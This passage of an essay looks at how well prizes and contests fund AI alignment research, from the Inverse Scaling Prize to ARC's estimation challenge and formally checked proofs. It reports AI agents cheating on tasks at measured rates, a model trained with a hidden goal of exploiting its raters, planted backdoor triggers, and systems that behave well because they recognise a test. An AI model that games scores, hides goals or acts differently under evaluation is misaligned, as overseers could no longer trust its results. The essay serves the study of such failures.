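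One winning task, called hindsight neglect, asked whether someone had been right to take a bet, given the odds. In every example in the prompt, a good bet won or a bad bet lost. Larger models were more likely to wrongly learn from these examples to judge a bet by its outcome. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model got almost every question right, as a comment on *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* points out. OpenAI didn't make clear whether this came from the model's size or from training aimed at such mistakes.

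Google researchers also found that some of the trends reversed in their largest model. An organiser of the contest objected that the researchers had changed some of the tasks, for instance by adding a worked example, which is a large hint. The original findings may well have been correct for the models of 2022, but people mainly cared whether they would hold for later models, which a four-month contest couldn't test. A sponsor could hold back part of the prize until the next generation of models is available, and keep some of the winning tasks secret so that developers can't train on them.

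OpenAI used one of the winning ideas, a test of whether a model judges bets correctly, to evaluate GPT-4. A model that fails this test lacks an ability, but its failure is weak evidence about whether it has goals its developers didn't intend.

### The Alignment Awards and SafeBench

The Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022, offered up to $100,000 for work on two theoretical problems. The first, the shutdown problem, is to design a capable AI system that lets people switch it off and doesn't try to influence whether they do. The second, goal misgeneralisation, occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training but makes it behave wrongly in new situations. For example, if the coin is always at the far end of a video-game level during training, a system may learn to run to the end, and will then ignore the coin if someone moves it.

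Entrants began with an essay and could receive feedback on it. The organisers expected most of the money to go to people who then did substantial further research, which makes the awards a mixture of prize and grant. The philosopher Elliott Thornley entered a proposal to give AI systems no preference about how long they run before someone shuts them down. Thornley and colleagues later trained small agents this way in simple simulated worlds.

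SafeBench, run by the Center for AI Safety, offered $250,000 for new tests of AI safety. In 2025 it gave three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The top winners included Cybench, which measures hacking ability, and AgentDojo, which measures whether instructions hidden in emails or web pages can take control of an AI agent. British and American government testers had already used Cybench in 2024. The judges evidently picked useful work, but they rewarded tests already in use, so it is hard to say how much the prize added.

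### A contest with an automatic score

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried a very different kind of prize. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest to estimate a neural network's average output over random inputs, using the network's weights and a limited amount of computing. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and its weights determine how each layer affects the next. The networks in the contest have random weights, so they don't do anything useful.

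The easy method is sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. Sampling works badly for rare events. If a model behaves dangerously on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss the danger 99.9 percent of the time. ARC hopes to predict such behaviour by analysing the weights, and is starting with random networks, which are easier. Its existing methods beat sampling on networks with wide layers but fail when there are many layers.

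The first main phase offered $50,000, and the second $100,000. AIcrowd, the company that hosts the contest, planned to split the $100,000 into $80,000 for the three best scores and $20,000 for the best idea. It would calculate the final ranking on networks that no contestant had seen. Contestants could use AI systems as much as they liked, and one said Claude had written every line of the code.

Even with automatic scoring, ARC had to decide what it wanted from the contest. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in the first phase were mostly variations on sampling. The organisers therefore made the networks four times wider and half as deep, to give the methods ARC preferred a better chance. They also tightened the rules on code so every calculation would count against the limit. ARC had said that contestants could use any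 method, but it mainly wanted to understand networks better, and accurate answers were only a sign of that understanding.

The separate award for ideas deals with this more directly. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) says the award will go to whichever method most improves understanding, and that ARC is less interested in opaque code tuned by an AI system for a high score. This brings back expert judgment, but only for a fifth of the second phase's money and mainly for entries that already score well. Submissions closed in October, so it is too early to know whether ARC will use any of the results. A second contest, the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), also closed that month.

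### Conditions for a prize

These contests and the earlier cases suggest six conditions under which a prize is likely to work well.

First, the sponsor should be able to state the goal without naming the method. DARPA could ask for a vehicle that crosses a desert, but ARC had to change its networks when contestants reached the stated goal in a way it had not hoped for.

Judging should also be quick and reliable. ARC's staff had to read 197 proposals on latent knowledge, and the AI Alignment Prize ended partly because of the time it required from its organisers.

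For a problem to suit a prize, there should be capable people whom the funder doesn't already know about, since it could give grants to the ones it knows. Those people also have to be able to enter, which is easier when an entry takes 30 hours of work than when it requires a large computing cluster.

A problem suits a prize better if secrecy between contestants would do little harm. Secrecy does more harm when others need partial results to protect the public. ARC reduced the harm from secrecy in its 2022 contest by publishing counterexamples to popular ideas while the contest was running. New proposals then had to address those counterexamples.

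The last condition is that the score should be hard to game. This condition has become harder to meet because AI agents now do much of the work in computing contests. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios and found large differences between models (*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, December 2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
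| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate is a problem for a contest with many entries. Suppose 100 contestants each let an agent write their entry, and each entry independently has a 0.8 percent chance of depending on cheating. The chance that at least one does is 55 percent, and at a rate of 4.1 percent it is over 98 percent. Cheating is also likely to raise an entry's score, so the winning entry is more likely than the average entry to depend on it, perhaps without the contestant's knowledge. Rates in a real contest could be higher or lower, since they depend on the task and on how closely people supervise their agents.

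ARC warned contestants that the program counting their calculations can be fooled, and made them responsible for what their agents did. AIcrowd runs automatic checks on each submission, and a person reviews anything they leave unresolved. A sponsor offering a large prize should probably have someone examine every leading entry, and budget for it.

The table applies the six conditions to four kinds of alignment problem.

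| Condition | Formal theorem | Planted flaw in a model | New conceptual idea | Method for stronger systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stated without the method | Yes, once someone has written it formally | Yes | Rarely | Only vaguely |
| Cheap, reliable judging | Yes, with a proof checker | Yes, the sponsor knows the answer | No | No |
| Capable outsiders | Many | Many | Some | Few outside AI companies |
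| Affordable entry | Usually | Yes, for small models | Yes | No |
| Little harm from secrecy | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
| Score hard to game | Yes, if the statement is right | Only with fresh tests | Partly | No |

### Formal theorems and the Millennium Prizes

A theorem meets more of these conditions than any other kind of problem. In a famous test of prizes for theorems, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000 for the solution to each of seven problems. Until 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and experts spent several years checking it. Perelman turned down the money in 2010, partly because the institute had not given equal credit to Richard Hamilton, whose work the proof built on.

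AI systems then produced computer-checked solutions to two more within three months. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

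The $1 million offers probably contributed little to these results. AI companies had much stronger reasons to solve famous problems, such as showing what their models could do, and the Riemann hypothesis was famous long before 2000. Problems without a prize were also solved at the same time. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, and very few of those 100 carried a reward this large. The institute may have helped more by having experts write a precise statement of each problem, which gave everyone the same target.

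The institute pays only for complete solutions. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined, which is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, showing that the theory has a "mass gap", was still open in late November, so this large advance did not qualify for the $1 million.

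The exact wording of a prize problem also matters. The official Navier–Stokes problem lets a solver show that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI did this. Two months later, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that the equations can break down without any force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). A prize for the first solution would not reward this stronger result.

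Proof checkers can't settle who deserves credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross et al., 2026) that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human research it relied on. The Clay Institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication and allow the institute to divide a prize or include people who did earlier work. Lean has made much of that wait unnecessary for checking proofs, but the institute may still need the time to decide who should be paid.

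### What proof checking changes for alignment theory

If a sponsor can write an alignment question as a formal statement, it can now accept thousands of proofs from anyone, including AI agents, and judge them at almost no cost. A formal statement would have removed the fuzzy judgments from ARC's 2022 contest. It would also make payment more certain, because the sponsor couldn't easily reject a checked proof as inadequate.

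When a prize is for a proof, the difficulty lies in writing the statement to be proved. Suppose a sponsor offers $1 million for a proof that some training method always produces an honest reporter, given certain assumptions about how the model represents the world. A computer can check that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that real models satisfy them. A contestant might also find a proof that exploits a flaw in the definitions and teaches nobody anything. The sponsor could first offer smaller rewards for finding faults in the statement, and announce the main prize only after people have stopped finding them.

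A sponsor who offers a prize for a proof should usually pay for a disproof as well. The Clay Institute's rules for the Navier–Stokes prize accept either a proof that smooth solutions always exist or a proof that they sometimes don't. In alignment, a proof that no method of a certain kind can work would save other researchers from trying such methods, though prizes rarely reward negative results like this.

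People may also need to understand the proof. Researchers reduced the 17 million lines for the Riemann hypothesis to 76,000 within days, but that is still far too long for most people to read. Knowing that a statement is true may be enough to claim a prize in pure mathematics, but alignment researchers more often want to know why it is true, so they can adapt the argument to messier real systems. A separate award for the best explanation, like ARC's award for ideas, would help.

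Cheap AI proofs also weaken one reason for offering a prize. If a company's agents can settle a question in a few days, the sponsor could pay for the computing directly and keep the right to publish everything. A prize is still useful when the sponsor doesn't know which system or mathematician is most likely to succeed. But if success depends mainly on access to the strongest models, a prize may just send money to the companies that own them.

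### Finding planted flaws

A sponsor can also train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then ask contestants to find out what is wrong with it, much as DARPA did with software in its AI Cyber Challenge. At the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, contestants in the Trojan Detection Challenge had to distinguish networks with hidden triggers from clean ones.

In a 2025 research project, Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that rate its answers, then asked four teams to discover this hidden goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A sponsor running such a contest in public would have to release the model's weights, which is reasonable for a small model but not for one that could help people do serious harm.

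A contest with many entrants needs a large number of test models. Suppose contestants have to label 20 models, half of them flawed, and anyone who gets at least 15 right wins. Someone guessing at random has a 2 percent chance of winning, so 100 guessers have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one winner. With 200 models and the same 75 percent standard, a lucky win is practically impossible. The sponsor also has to penalise false alarms, or contestants can call every model flawed.

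A more serious weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Contestants can learn the habits of whoever planted them, and a method that detects those habits might miss a goal that arose by accident in ordinary training. The sponsor could hire several independent teams to plant flaws in different ways and reserve one team's models for the final. The Alignment Research Center has studied a formal definition of hidden triggers, so the sponsor could also offer prizes for theorems about when detection is possible.

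Within those limits, this is probably the best practical use of prizes in alignment. Entering takes fairly few resources, outsiders with unusual methods can compete on equal terms, and a better detector would be useful even if its inventor didn't fully understand why it works.

### New ideas

Some of the most valuable work in alignment consists of noticing a problem or finding a better way to describe it. *Embedded Agency* and the original report on latent knowledge are both examples. Nobody can specify such a contribution in advance, because doing so would require already having the idea.

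A recognition prize fits this work better than an inducement prize. Judges can wait a few years to see which ideas other researchers use, which is a better way to choose winners than relying on first impressions. Authors also have a strong reason to publish early, so secrecy does less harm. The Corrigibility Research Fund already pays for existing work this way.

Such a prize mostly helps people who can already support themselves. One participant in the discussion about the AI Alignment Prize proposed two awards. The first would bring prestige to the field. The second would continuously pay people without other funding for good work, minus any salary or grants they had received for it. Slepnev came to think that beginners need gradual rewards instead of a competition, perhaps a flat payment for studying and mentoring. A small grant would probably help beginners more than a small chance of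 winning a prize.

Prestige might still make a recognition prize worthwhile, as it seems to have done for the English agricultural medals. But a new alignment prize would first have to earn similar trust, probably by choosing good winners for several years.

### Methods for systems stronger than today's

Prizes are least suited to the result funders want most, a method for aligning systems more capable than the people checking them. Safety tests give only indirect evidence, as Bowkis and colleagues warned, and a system may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Teams outside the largest AI companies usually can't train the strongest models. Everyone would be safer if a team with a working method published it immediately instead of waiting for a contest to end.

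A sponsor could offer the prize for a smaller version of the problem, such as training a strong model with a weak supervisor. But a prize based on the score in Wen and colleagues' experiment would have paid in full for a method that then made no clear difference in Anthropic's training system. Williams distinguishes prizes for showing that something is possible, like the Ansari X Prize, from prizes for a product that people can use at scale. An alignment contest today can pay for a demonstration on current models, but the demonstration would not establish whether the method will work on later ones.

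Sponsors could give teams with fragile methods less reason to enter by withholding part of the payment until a method still works on the next generation of models. A delayed award of $1 million would be worth about $900,000 to a team that is 90 percent sure its method will last, and about $200,000 to a team that is 20 percent sure. However, teams with lasting methods would have to wait longer for their money, and many would need a grant in the meantime.

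The sponsor might instead pay when AI companies adopt the method, as the American utilities paid when refrigerators were sold. This would reward cheap, practical methods, which matters because a method protects people only if companies use it. But adoption would show only that developers find the method acceptable, not that it will keep a stronger system under control. A company may adopt an alignment method because it is convenient or makes a product more popular, whereas a family that buys a refrigerator can tell whether it keeps food cold.
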